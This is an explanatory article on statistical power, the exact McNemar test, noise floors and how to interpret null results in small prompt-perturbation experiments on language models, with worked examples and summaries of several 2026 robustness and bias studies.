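# Statistical power and evidence of absence in small prompt-perturbation experiments on language models

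## Testing whether a changed prompt changed the answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to other text, called the prompt. Two prompts with the same meaning can get different replies, and researchers measure how much this matters with prompt-perturbation experiments. They take a set of questions, change the prompt in one deliberate way (the perturbation), give both versions to the same model and compare the answers. The perturbation may be a rewording, a swapped detail such as a patient's sex, or an added irrelevant sentence.

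Some researchers run these experiments to find an effect, while others hope to find none because they want an existing result to hold for more than one phrasing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, includes a check of the second kind. A separate model rewrote each of 285 prompts, and the study compared the 262 rewrites that passed a quality review with the originals. Many experiments are far smaller. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models decline engineering problems that have no solution, using a main set of 20 impossible beams and 18 impossible disks. Rewording the instruction about when to decline made models decline more often on the original beams, but not consistently on new designs.

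With a few dozen questions, chance can easily hide a real effect. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. A test with low power will usually find no effect, whether or not one exists. Evidence of absence, meaning good reason to believe that an effect is missing or negligible, therefore requires more than a failure to find one.

### Forty questions and eight rewordings

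A hypothetical experiment uses 40 yes/no questions and eight ways of rewording them, A to H. Each rewording is a rule applied to all 40 questions, such as turning formal language into casual language. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about chest X-rays, includes real pairs of this kind, such as "Is there evidence of mass?" and "Can you see a tumor?". The experimenter asks one model each question once in the original wording and once in each rewording, collecting 360 answers, and then compares the answers to each rewording with the answers to the original.

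Each comparison consists of 40 pairs of yes/no answers. A pair is concordant if the two answers agree and discordant if they differ. The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changed in either direction. The net shift is the share that changed in one direction minus the share that changed in the other. Under rewording D, for example, eight answers changed to no and one changed to yes, so the flip rate is 9/40, or 22.5%, and the net shift is 7/40, or 17.5 percentage points towards no. Flip rates of this order do occur. In the chest X-ray work, the model flipped 23 of 158 yes/no answers (14.6%) before the researchers retrained it.

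### Why the comparison uses pairs

Suppose the original wording drew 24 yes answers from 40 questions, and rewording C turned six of those into no and changed nothing else, leaving 18. The totals alone would be weak evidence that the rewording had an effect, because two unrelated batches of 40 questions from the same pool would differ by at least that much roughly one time in five.

Both batches of answers come from the same questions. Some questions get a yes from almost any model in almost any wording and others almost never do, and this variation causes most of the noise in the totals. Comparing the answers question by question removes this variation, because it is the same in both batches. The comparison then shows 34 unchanged answers and six changes, all in one direction, which looks much less like luck.

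The 34 unchanged answers carry no information about which wording favours yes. A question that drew yes both times is consistent with a shift towards no, a shift towards yes, or no shift at all. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) states that the effective sample size of a paired comparison is the number of discordant pairs, not the number of questions. In one of its own comparisons, on 200 questions about videos, the two methods differed on only 35, and those split 18 to 17. The unchanged answers still affect the size of the net shift because they are included in the denominator.

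### The exact McNemar test

The standard test for such pairs goes back to the psychologist Quinn McNemar's *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947), which gave two formulas for judging the difference. Both rely on an approximation that can fail when the counts are small, so the traditional advice for small samples is to use the exact version of the test, which requires only the probabilities of fair coin tosses.

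The test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption of no effect, which here means that the rewording doesn't change the probability of a yes. Individual answers can still change, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can get a yes on one run and a no on the next. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical model ten times on each of sixteen made-up patient cases without altering anything, and 8.7% of the paired decisions still differed. At that rate, 40 questions would produce three or four discordant pairs with no rewording at all. Under the null hypothesis, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, each discordant pair is as likely to go from yes to no as from no to yes. The test is therefore valid even with a single answer per wording, provided that the questions are independent.

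Each changed answer is then like the toss of a fair coin, heads for a change to no and tails for a change to yes. Under rewording E five answers changed, all to no. Five tosses have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 equally likely sequences, and one of them is all heads, so the probability is 1/32. The experimenter had no direction in mind beforehand and would have found five changes to yes just as striking, so the all-tails sequence counts as well. That gives 2/32, or 0.0625. In general, when *d* answers change and all of them go the same way,

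$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{d}.$$

Six changes give 0.031, seven give 0.0156 and nine give 0.0039.

When answers change in both directions, the calculation has to include every split at least as lopsided as the observed one. Under rewording D, eight answers changed to no and one changed to yes. Nine coin tosses have 512 possible sequences, of which one has no tails and nine have exactly one. Doubling those ten to count the opposite direction gives 20/512, or 0.039. For rewording G, which had a three-to-one split, the same method gives 2 × (1 + 4)/16 = 0.625. An even split gets the value 1, because every possible split is at least as lopsided. Rewording H, where no answers changed, also gets 1.

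| Rewording | Changed to no | Changed to yes | Flip rate | Net shift towards no (points) | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 22.5% | 22.5 | 0.0039 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 17.5% | 17.5 | 0.0156 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 15% | 15 | 0.031 |
| D | 8 | 1 | 22.5% | 17.5 | 0.039 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 12.5% | 12.5 | 0.0625 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| G | 3 | 1 | 10% | 5 | 0.625 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

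Rewordings B and D have the same net shift but different p-values because one answer in D changed in the opposite direction from the others. The p-values in the last column don't depend on the total number of items, 40. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a 20-item example in which eight answers change in one direction and one changes in the other. The p-value is 0.039, the same as for D, although the net shift is 35 points instead of 17.5.

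### P-values and the significance level

The last column gives p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation are correct. For rewording C, this means that if the wording made no difference, all six changed answers would go in the same direction about 3% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the wording makes no difference. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list that misreading first of the 25 in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They point out that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so it can't also give the probability that the hypothesis is true.

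The experimenter rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the significance level, which by convention is usually 0.05. The experimenter chooses this level before seeing any data, then calculates the p-value from the data. At 0.05, rewordings A to D give significant results and E to H give null results. With five or fewer changed answers, no split can be significant at this level, because even the most extreme, five to zero, gives a p-value of 0.0625.

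Rewording E misses significance by a single answer, so the result depends on the choice of test. A one-sided test, which counts only changes towards no, would halve its p-value to 0.031. That is legitimate if the experimenter set out to test for a shift towards no, but not if the idea came from looking at the five answers. The mid-p test, a less strict relative of the exact test, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value, which also gives 0.031 for E. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test over 9,595 scenarios and advised against reporting the exact one because it misses too many real effects. Their case is good, but the exact test is easy to do by hand and never exceeds the stated rate of false alarms. The mid-p test does not guarantee this, though it stayed within the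 rate in every scenario they tried. If the experimenter chose the exact two-sided test in advance, E is narrowly a null result.

### Two ways to be wrong

A type I error, or false alarm, is rejecting a true null hypothesis. A type II error, or miss, is failing to reject a false one. Any result for rewordings A to D could be a type I error, and any result for E to H could be a type II error, but the table alone isn't enough to tell which results are errors.

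A 5% significance level caps each test's type I error rate at 5%. The exact test's rate is often well below the cap because its p-value can take only certain values. With nine changed answers, splits of 9 to 0 and 8 to 1 in either direction are significant, and together they occur by chance 3.9% of the time. With eight changed answers, only 8 to 0 is significant (7 to 1 gives p = 0.070), and the type I error rate drops to 0.8%. With five or fewer, no split is significant, so the rate is zero. For experiments with 35 to 60 pairs, Fagerland and colleagues found an average type I error rate of 2.1% and a maximum of 3.1%. The cap applies to each test separately, so eight tests give eight chances of a type I error. Researchers who run several tests at once therefore use corrections such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

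The type II error rate has no such cap. It depends on the size of the true effect, as does power, which is one minus that rate. A rewording that moves one answer in ten from yes to no, and none from no to yes, would change four of the 40 answers on average, but significance requires at least six. The experimenter would miss this effect more often than find it, even though changing a tenth of all answers is not trivial. Power is always calculated for a stated effect, and the experimenter can work it out before asking the model anything.

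### Confidence intervals

A p-value measures how well the data fit the hypothesis of zero effect. A 95% confidence interval applies the same test to other effect sizes as well, and contains every one that the test would not reject at the 0.05 level. If experimenters computed such intervals in a long series of sound experiments, at least about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes this long-run performance of the method, not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value.

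The exact McNemar test has a matching confidence interval for the long-run share of changed answers that switch to no, where 50% means no net shift. This interval runs from 54% to 100% for rewording C and from 48% to 100% for E. The two are almost the same, but only C's excludes 50%, so only C's result counts as significant. For G, which had four changed answers, the interval runs from 19% to over 99%, so the data are compatible with a strong tendency in either direction.

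Rewording H changed no answers, so there is no direction of change to report, but the experimenter can still calculate an interval for its flip rate, which runs from 0% to 8.8%. If the rewording flipped 8.8% of answers in the long run, a set of 40 questions would still show no change about 2.5% of the time. The net shift cannot exceed the flip rate, but it could still be several points in either direction.

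### The four null results

Results like those for rewordings E to H tend to be published as "the wording made no difference". All four had p-values above 0.05, but E moved five answers the same way, F changed eight answers in ways that cancelled out, G changed four, and H changed none. Researchers with similar results have sometimes been more careful. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared a model's scores for damaged recordings with those of human listeners, using at most eight clips per comparison. They found no significant difference in 41 of 48 comparisons and attributed this to a lack of power, not to agreement between the model and the listeners. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which used 400 items where the invented experiment has 40 questions, advises readers to treat a non-significant difference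 as "no evidence of effect at n=400" and not as "no effect".

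## What "no effect" can mean

"The wording made no difference" could mean any of four things, and the same 40 pairs of answers can fit one and contradict another.

| Claim | What it requires | Rewording F | Rewording H |
|---|---|---|---|
| No net shift | Changes to yes and changes to no balance out | Fits: four each way | Fits: none either way |
| No flips | No answer changes | False: eight of 40 changed | True of these 40 pairs |
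| No change in probabilities | Every question keeps exactly the same chance of a yes | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| No excess over a harmless edit | The rewording changes answers no more than an edit that shouldn't matter | Can't tell without such an edit | No excess in these 40 pairs |

The exact McNemar test can't distinguish F from H, because it depends only on the balance between changes to yes and changes to no. A bigger experiment would not help. If 4,000 questions produced 400 changes in each direction, the p-value would still be 1.

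Changes in individual answers that cancel out overall are a problem for some uses but not others. A researcher who reports that a model answers yes to 60% of a set of questions, and wants the figure to hold for other phrasings, needs only the net shift to be close to zero. A doctor who asks the model about one patient needs that patient's answer to stay the same, even if an opposite change in another patient's answer would keep the overall rate constant.

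The relation between the claims is easier to see in terms of probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model answers yes to question $i$ in the original wording and $q_i$ the probability in the new wording. Over *n* questions, with separate random draws for each answer, the long-run values are

$$\text{net shift towards no} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - q_i), \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p_i(1-q_i) + (1-p_i)q_i\big].$$

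If every $q_i$ equals $p_i$, the net shift is zero, but it can also be zero when rises on some questions cancel falls on others. The probabilities can also change without producing any flips. Suppose the model gave its usual answer to every question 99% of the time in the original wording and 97% of the time in rewording H. An experiment with forty questions would still show no flips about one time in five.

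Flips can also occur when the rewording does nothing. Two different models could have produced the results for F. One always gives the same answer to the same wording, and the rewording reliably turns four yeses into noes and four noes into yeses. The other gives its usual answer 89% of the time under either wording, so about 20% of its answers (2 × 0.89 × 0.11) differ between any two runs. The experimenter can't tell these models apart from one answer per wording, and would have to ask the original question more than once.

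### How much identical prompts differ

The flip rate between two runs of an unchanged prompt is the noise floor. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured it while auditing models for gender bias in assigning emergency patients to one of five urgency levels. They sent 500 patient descriptions to Gemini-3-Flash twice, with identical text and settings. The temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, was zero, so the model should have picked the most probable word each time. Even so, two of the 500 urgency levels (0.4%) changed. Changing the patient's gender and first name changed 11.7% of that model's assignments, far more than this floor. The retest ran on a different hosting service from the main experiment, so the floor is only approximate.

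The other four models had no retest, but another part of the audit offers a rough substitute. In one version of the prompt, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender, which should have made the two descriptions in each pair identical, since they differed only in name and gender. Gemini-3-Flash still gave different answers within 0.5% of pairs, close to its retest floor. The rate was 4.8% for GPT-4.1-Nano, 11.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 13.5% for Mistral-Small-3.2 and 63.5% for Nemotron-3-Super, all at temperature zero. If those figures are mostly noise, the 5% that Young and Matthews allowed for random variation was far too low for three of their five models.

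Swapping gender and name flipped 12.0% of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, almost the same as the 11.9% that flipped when the text contained no name or gender. Comparing flip rates would therefore show no effect. But when gender was visible, flips that gave the woman the less urgent level outnumbered flips that gave it to the man by 2.15 to 1, a net shift of roughly four percentage points against women. When gender was hidden, the ratio was 1.00. Rewording F could have the opposite pattern, with real flips but no net shift.

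Whether F's eight flips are surprising depends on the floor. If the floor is 0.4%, a set of 40 questions would produce even one flip only about one time in seven. If it is 8.7%, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found for their medical model, eight or more flips would occur about 2% of the time, so eight flips would be decent evidence that the rewording has an effect. If it is 20%, eight flips is the expected number. The experimenter who asked each question only once in the original wording doesn't know which of these applies.

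### Stable averages and unstable questions

Cancelling changes like those F might contain do occur in practice. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed meaningless text before questions from four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The text consisted of pseudo-words, which were random strings of three to eight letters, filtered to remove anything resembling common English. They made ten such contexts, each about 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each question, they collected 20 answers without any context and 20 with one, two for each of the ten contexts. Another model graded each answer as correct or incorrect, so the changes here are between right and wrong instead of yes and no.

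For each question *i* they calculated $\Delta_i$, the share of correct answers with context minus the share without it. The mean of these values is the average change in accuracy, the counterpart of the net shift. Their instability measure drops the signs before averaging over the *N* questions:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

If one question falls from 90% correct to 50% and another rises from 50% to 90%, the average change is zero, even though accuracy on each question changed by 40 points.

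Ignoring the signs of the differences also stops random errors from cancelling. A question that a model gets right half the time will show a gap of about 13 points, on average, between two batches of 20 answers to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a noise floor by simulating an experiment in which context had no effect. They drew both the "with context" and the "without context" answers at random from the real answers without context, and calculated the instability. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the mean simulated instability from the observed value. The table gives their results for six models on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

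| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | Observed instability | Noise floor | Adjusted instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 |

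GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 points more than the noise floor. Average accuracy did change in other cases, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their noise correction is crude, but they have better evidence that the changes are real. They split each model's answers at random into two halves and calculated every question's change in each half. On MMLU-Pro, the two sets of changes had an average correlation of 0.73 across the eight models they tested, and 0.77 for GPT-4.1. Pure noise would give a correlation near zero. The correlation between different models was 0.00, so which questions the pseudo-words affect depends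 on the model, and nobody could identify them by reading the questions.

If anything, the adjusted figures are too low. Noise inflates the absolute value of a change less when the true change is large than when it is zero, so subtracting the whole noise floor removes too much. The measure also averages over the ten contexts before taking absolute values, so a question counts as stable if one string of pseudo-words helps and another hurts equally.

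The 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most together accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change. In a set of 40, that would be about four questions at each end, much like F.

### Testing for any change in the answers

Some tests check for any kind of change in the model's possible replies, so effects don't have to share a direction. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses the null hypothesis that the original and altered prompts have exactly the same output distribution, meaning that each possible reply has the same probability under both prompts. The method works on one prompt at a time and handles free text as well as yes/no answers.

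The tester collects *k* replies to each version. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester then calculates how similar the original replies are to one another and how similar they are to the replies to the altered prompt. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, compares these two sets of similarity scores. It is zero when the distributions are identical. To get a p-value, the tester pools all 2*k* replies, deals them at random into two groups many times over, and recalculates the divergence after each deal. If *B* deals produce *c* divergences at least as large as the real one, then

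$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

This works because, under the null hypothesis, it doesn't matter which prompt a reply came from.

Rauba and colleagues tested the effect of putting an instruction to play a role before a healthcare question. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, gave a significant result, while a comedian and a reviewer for an AI conference did. They take this as a sign that large models are stable under roles that shouldn't matter, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The child role had a divergence of 0.27 and was not significant, while the reviewer's, at 0.28, was significant at the 0.01 level. The robot from the future, which they expected to change the answers, also had no significant effect. The medical roles had divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, which does not by itself indicate an effect because two finite batches of replies will nearly always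 differ somewhat. In principle, Rauba and colleagues interpret a null result carefully, as no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, which leaves room for differences in the full distribution.

Exact equality has a deeper problem as a null hypothesis, because we have no reason to expect two wordings of a prompt to produce exactly the same probabilities. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens before it, so changing the wording changes the inputs to a very long calculation. The resulting difference may be too small to matter in practice, but with enough replies a test will still reject the null hypothesis. If a rewording lowered the chance of a yes from 90% to 89%, about 15,000 answers to each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

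Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) start from this problem in *Testing for LLM response differences*. One irrelevant change they consider is whether the name Fisher is written with dots in the query. When they collected many responses, such changes produced p-values very different from those of a control comparison, and the test rejected equality even though a user would consider the two queries the same. With few responses, it would usually fail to reject. A null result from a test of exact equality therefore depends heavily on how many responses the experimenter collected, so it is more useful to ask how large the change is.

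One solution is to fix a size below which a change doesn't matter. Another, used by Acharyya and colleagues, is to widen the null hypothesis. The user lists queries that ought to be equivalent, each with its own probability of getting a yes. The null hypothesis is that the new query's probability matches one of these. Suppose a question gets a yes 62% of the time, and two harmless rewordings get 65% and 68%. A new wording that gets 68% is consistent with the null hypothesis, even though it differs from the original, but one that gets 85% is not. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis because it covers several possible values instead of one.

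The tester doesn't know these probabilities in advance and has to estimate them from a limited number of responses, which leaves fewer for the new query. For yes/no responses, Acharyya and colleagues prove that their test is asymptotically valid and consistent, meaning that as the number of responses grows, the false-alarm rate stays within its limit and the power against any query outside the set approaches 100%. Neither property guarantees much with a few dozen responses. The result also depends on the list of paraphrases. If the user includes an odd one to which the model responds very differently, the null hypothesis allows a large effect.

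### Comparison with a paraphrase

The same idea can apply across a whole set of questions. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) examine experiments that change one detail, such as a patient's gender, and attribute any change in the answers to that detail. They argue that no edit changes only the detail. Replacing "he" with "she" also changes the tokens, and models react to that too. So they also paraphrase each original question in a way that changes about the same share of the tokens but should keep the meaning, and test whether the targeted edit changes the answers more than the paraphrase does.

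The first demonstration used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those where gender matters clinically. In a model with 8 billion parameters, swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.27). Someone who saw only the 14.9% might have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, and the difference was significant (p = 0.038).

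The two results are compatible. A 95% confidence interval for the 8-billion-parameter model's excess sensitivity to gender, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from roughly −2 to +3 points. That range includes the larger model's significant excess of 1.4 points, so the smaller model could have the same excess, or twice as much.

Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, an earlier benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence models' medical advice. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes/no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs resources such as lab tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or added colourful language (exclamations, "really"). Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests against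 the paraphrase baseline. Within each group of 12 tests, Yang and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.004. Five of the 120 tests met this threshold, all for colourful language in the smaller model, so neither gender edit differed significantly from the baseline.

They also compared the edits with a noise floor, the variation among repeated answers to the same prompt, drawing ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition alone did, but in 12 of those 14 the change did not exceed the paraphrase baseline on any measure. Many of the edits thus have some effect, but Yang and colleagues could not distinguish it from the effect of rewording. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the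 change of baseline doesn't fully explain the drop from 14 to two.

### Flip rates and probabilities

The five measures in these tests differed in how well they could detect effects. Three, including the flip rate, use only the final yes or no. The other two, including the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compare the model's probabilities for each answer. If the probability of a yes falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still yes, so a measure based only on final answers may miss the change.

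To find out how much this matters, Yang and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true effect. They started with the models' actual log-odds of a yes on the unedited prompts (the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)). They added random noise to imitate a paraphrase, and the same amount of noise plus the edit's effect to imitate a targeted edit. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. In a typical case, the flip rate detected the effect only about 5% of the time, the rate expected from false alarms alone, at effect sizes that the probability-based measures detected nearly every time. On the question about resources, to which the smaller model said yes for 99 of 100 patients, the two other answer-based measures never detected an effect of any size.

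Of the 120 tests, 72 used answer-based measures, for which a null result was likely whether or not the edit mattered. The other 48 used probability-based measures and are much better evidence. They include four of the five significant results. But they aren't 48 independent pieces of evidence, because both measures use the same model outputs.

The simulation also has limits. The answer-based measures were computed from randomly drawn answers, while the probability-based ones used exact probabilities, an advantage that an experimenter has only if the model's provider reveals them. The simulated effect also moved the log-odds up and down with no preferred direction, so the simulation does not estimate the power of the McNemar test, which tests for a net shift.

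An experiment with real text shows the same gap. Yang and colleagues gave models biographies of professors and nurses, asked for the person's profession, and swapped the gender. In one model, changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. That is enough to turn a 50% chance into 38%, but most answers had probabilities too far from 50% for the shift to flip them. On a set of 1,724 biographies, the swap flipped only 0.3 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase, which was not significant (p = 0.093), so a study that measured only the flip rate would have reported no gender effect. A regression that estimated the direction of the shift on the same biographies detected it with a p-value far below one in a billion.

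### Whether the baseline makes a null result too easy

Comparing an edit with a paraphrase is a stricter test than comparing it with no edit, and a strict enough test would hide any effect. Yang and colleagues concede that if a paraphrase accidentally alters the meaning, the baseline includes a real effect that the targeted edit has to beat. This is a minor concern for the gender edits in MedPerturb, because they and their matching paraphrases changed few tokens. One paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly", and 98% of the paraphrases were within half a percentage point of the intended share of tokens. The gender edits also did not exceed a second, lighter baseline, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

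The null results for writing style are less secure. The median edit for uncertain or colourful language changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained, and a paraphrase that changes a medical case that much can hardly be called harmless. Both styles had significant effects when compared with the added sentence. That comparison is biased towards finding an effect, because the sentence changes far fewer tokens and Yang and colleagues showed that flip rates tend to rise with the share of tokens changed. Even so, the same data can support or contradict "no effect beyond a harmless edit", depending on which edit is used for comparison.

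A baseline also adds noise, which matters most in small experiments. Suppose that the experimenter with 40 questions adds a harmless paraphrase as a baseline and it flips four answers, while rewording F flips eight. The exact test uses only the questions that one edit flipped and the other didn't. If the flips don't overlap, the split is eight to four and p = 0.39. If all four of the paraphrase's flips are among F's eight, the split is four to zero and p = 0.125. Rewording F can't reach significance here, whatever the overlap, even though it flips twice as many answers as the baseline. Yang and colleagues checked that their method finds an enormous effect, but that is little evidence of its power to find moderate ones.

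A more serious objection is that most of their tests measure how much the answers changed and ignore the direction, so they can miss a systematic bias if a paraphrase scatters answers at random by the same amount. DeepSeek-V3.1's triage decisions fit that description, with equal flip rates and a two-to-one imbalance against women. Yang and colleagues' own reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes/no decisions about people, may contain another case. Changing the described person from white to Black raised the larger model's log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, which would turn a 50% chance into 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes was significant against the paraphrase baseline. But a paraphrase that raised the log-odds by one in half of the 70 scenarios and lowered them by one in the other half would produce a similar amount of change with no net shift. The tests they used there could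 not distinguish the two, but their regression method can, and it did so in the experiment with biographies.

Yang and colleagues advise readers to take their null results as "indistinguishability from the reference and not (necessarily) the absence of an effect". Comparing with a reference is the right way to decide whether gender differs from other things that change a model's answers, but it does not establish that the changes are small. In the MedQA experiment, about 137 of 919 diagnoses changed when the patient's gender did, and a similar number changed when a sentence was reworded.

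## How often a small test finds a real effect

A power calculation starts from an assumed effect. Suppose that in the long run a rewording turns 15% of answers from yes to no and 5% from no to yes. The flip rate is 20%, and the net shift is 10 percentage points towards no. A model that said yes to 60% of the questions in the original wording would say yes to 50% in the new one, a change most researchers would want to know about. With 40 questions, the exact McNemar test detects this effect about 17% of the time.

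### Adding up the power

The result of the exact test depends on how many answers change and how they split. Each of the 40 answers has a 20% chance of changing, so eight change on average, but the number varies a good deal from one experiment to the next.

Take the case of exactly six changes, which occurs 12.5% of the time. Each of the six goes to no with probability 0.15/0.20, or 75%, and the result is significant only if all six go the same way. The chance that all six go to no is 0.75⁶, or 17.8%. (The chance that all six go to yes is 0.02%, small enough to ignore.) So 12.5% × 17.8%, or 2.2%, of all experiments end with six changed answers and a significant result. The power is the sum of such products over every possible number of changes *d*:

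$$\text{power} = \sum_{d=0}^{40} \binom{40}{d}\, 0.2^{d}\, 0.8^{40-d} \times P(\text{significant split} \mid d).$$

Everything before the multiplication sign is the binomial probability of *d* changes in 40 questions.

| Changed answers | Probability | Significant splits towards no | Chance of such a split | Contribution to power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 16.1% | None | 0% | 0 |
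| 6 | 12.5% | 6–0 | 17.8% | 2.2 |
| 7 | 15.1% | 7–0 | 13.3% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 15.6% | 8–0 | 10.0% | 1.6 |
| 9 | 13.9% | 9–0, 8–1 | 30.0% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10.7% | 10–0, 9–1 | 24.4% | 2.6 |
| 11 | 7.3% | 11–0, 10–1 | 19.7% | 1.4 |
| 12 or more | 8.8% | Two or more exceptions allowed | 37% on average | 3.2 |
| Total | 100% | | | 17.2 |

In about one experiment in six, five or fewer answers change, so the test can't give a significant result. Eight changes are less likely to give a significant result than nine because all eight must go in the same direction, while one of the nine can go the other way.

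If all eight rewordings in the invented experiment had exactly this effect, the experimenter should expect one or two significant results. The experimenter would then naturally report that most rewordings made no difference, even though all eight did.

The test has much more power when all of the 20% of answers that change go from yes to no. Any experiment with six or more changes then gives a significant result, and the power is 84%, so the test misses this 20-point net shift about one time in six. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, here 80%. It is about 19 points if all changes go one way, and about 27 points if another 5% of answers change in the opposite direction.

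### What the exact test gives up

By the same calculation, if a rewording has no net effect but changes 10% of answers in each direction, the exact test gives a significant result 1.9% of the time. That is less than half of the 5% that the experimenter accepted, because exact p-values can take only certain values, and often none of these is just below 0.05. The effective threshold is therefore stricter than 0.05, which also makes real effects harder to detect and accounts for part of the missing power.

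The mid-p test recovers some of the lost power. On the same 40 questions, it has a power of 26% and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend this trade-off, and it is a good one here because it requires no extra questions. A one-sided exact test also reaches 26%, if the experimenter chose it in advance. But either test would still miss the effect about three times out of four, mainly because there are too few questions.

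### How many questions are enough

A standard formula gives the number of questions *n* needed for a chosen power:

$$n = \frac{\left[z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here ψ is the flip rate and δ is the net shift, both as fractions. The significance level is α and the power is 1 − β. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, which compares two ways of screening cancer patients for malnutrition, uses the same formula to plan its sample.

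The reasoning behind it is short. If the rewording has no net effect, the observed net shift varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(ψ/*n*), so it has to reach 1.96√(ψ/*n*) to be significant. If there is a true shift of δ, the observed shift varies around δ with a standard deviation of √((ψ − δ²)/*n*). It passes the threshold 80% of the time when δ exceeds the threshold by 0.84 of those standard deviations. Writing that as an equation and solving for *n* gives the formula. For the example,

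$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{0.20} + 0.84\sqrt{0.19}\right]^2}{0.01} \approx 155.$$

This is nearly four times as many questions as the experimenter has. Doubling the set to 80 would raise the exact test's power only to about 44%.

The formula also assumes a test based on the normal distribution. The exact test is more conservative, so its power is only about 75% with 155 questions, and it needs roughly 170 to reach 80%. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that published methods for this calculation give slightly different answers, and points to the program G*Power, which offers both approximate and exact versions. These differences matter little at the planning stage, because guesses about the flip rate and net shift are usually far less accurate than the formula.

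The next table gives the formula's answers for other assumptions.

| Flip rate | Net shift of 5 points | Net shift of 10 points | Net shift of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 | Impossible |
| 20% | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 | 57 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A few dozen questions are too few to reliably detect a change of five points, whatever the flip rate.

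For the same net shift, a lower flip rate raises power because changes that cancel out only add noise to this test. Some of these changes come from the model's own randomness, so making its answers to identical prompts more consistent also helps. The benefit is limited in a very small experiment. If 10% of answers change, all to no, the net shift is the same as in the main example and the flip rate is half as high, but power with 40 questions is still only 21%. This is because the experiment produces four changes on average, and a significant result requires at least six.

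### Graded outcomes

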